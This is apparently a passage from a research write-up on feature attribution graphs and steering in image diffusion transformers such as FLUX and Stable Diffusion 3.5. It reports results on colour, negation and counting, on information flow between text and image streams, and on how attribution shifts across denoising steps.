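| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Strongest on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Strongest compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

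The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. The graph also destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, the gap was only 2.5 points and also not significant. The evidence from two other generators is stronger. When the unchanged FLUX.1[dev] model drew the object red, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of pictures and co-activation in 62.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects on both generators, although this was assessed only with the vision-language model.

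This experiment tests what a graph adds to simpler methods of choosing features. It does not compare transcoders with SAEs, because every method used the same transcoder features.

#### Where steering failed

Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX usually draws a cat. A text feature for emptiness is active on "without", but amplifying it and related features only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Reversing the text features for cats removed the cat from every picture. The researchers conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but fails to pass it to the image. The feature may instead respond to words such as "empty" and "without" without representing what is missing.

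Amplifying the features for number words changed how many objects appeared but did not set an exact number. On prompts asking for five objects, the unchanged model drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying "three" lowered the average to 4.33, amplifying "seven" raised it to 8.05, and amplifying "five" raised it to 6.44.

Other findings are based mainly on inspection. For example, the graph for a watercolour feature contains features for pastel colours, haze and steam. Changing these features together altered the style in the examples shown, but the blind evaluation did not include this case.

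### Does the image also write to the text?

*DifFRACT* mostly traces paths from text to image. Its count of edges between the streams combines both directions, so the count doesn't show how much the image affects the text.

Mazur and colleagues suggest, based on the features they inspected, that information moves one way, from the text stream to the image stream. In block 6, text features respond to phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", while in block 18 most of the selected text features activate on tokens such as the end-of-sequence marker. The researchers propose that the image stream has already received the text's content by then.

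The content could also have moved to other text tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a prompt does not simply stay on the tokens that encode it. A feature that fires on an end marker could therefore carry information about the scene that a label based on the token would miss.

In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that information moves from image to text in FLUX.2, a later model that can edit a reference picture. They copied the text activations from an edit into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference. The new picture showed the reference's colour in every colour test and its style in 92% of style tests, but never a person's exact identity.

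Attention knockouts showed that the model uses this route. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the reference damaged colour and style far more than blocking the image tokens did. For a person's identity, blocking the image tokens did more damage. Ge and colleagues traced the transfer mainly to padding tokens, so positions that contain no words can carry visual content.

These results may not hold for FLUX.1[schnell], because a reference picture is clear at every step, while the only picture in the *DifFRACT* experiments is the noisy one the model is generating. Graphs that start from text features and count incoming edges from the image could measure how much the image influences the text in that model.

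### What happens between denoising steps

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four steps to see how circuits change as the noise disappears. They repeated this at matching noise levels in the other two generators. The table gives the average share of attribution that came from image sources, with the share of edges that cross between streams in brackets.

| Noise remaining | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
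|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1% (14.9%) | 22.1% (10.7%) | 8.5% (21.5%) |
| About 75% | 71.4% (9.4%) | 80.4% (5.4%) | 31.0% (20.3%) |
| About 50% | 88.9% (3.3%) | 89.2% (3.3%) | 43.8% (18.3%) |
| About 25% | 94.6% (2.0%) | 93.9% (2.2%) | 63.9% (12.4%) |

An intervention provides evidence for the shift in FLUX.1[schnell]. Reversing the text features for cats during the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2% of pictures, but doing so during the last two steps never removed it.

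Each graph starts from the current noisy image, which can already reflect the prompt's effect on earlier steps. If the word "red" makes a patch red during the first step, an image feature for red at the last step may get all its edge weight from the image and none from the word. A 94.6% image share therefore doesn't mean that the prompt contributed only about 5% of the content.

To follow "red" through the whole process, researchers would have to connect the graphs from successive steps. Connecting one step to the next is simple, because each step adds a scaled version of the network's output to the noisy picture. But the graphs don't trace the 41 blocks between the last block with transcoders and that output. The interventions run through these blocks, so they can show that an early change affects the final picture, but not how it does so.

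The same gap exists for text diffusion models, where *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) lists activation patching across denoising steps as an open question. In an image generator, a simple version would take the partly denoised picture from a run with the prompt "a cat" and finish it with the prompt "a dog". Repeating the test with the switch after a different step each time would show when the picture alone holds enough information to produce a cat.
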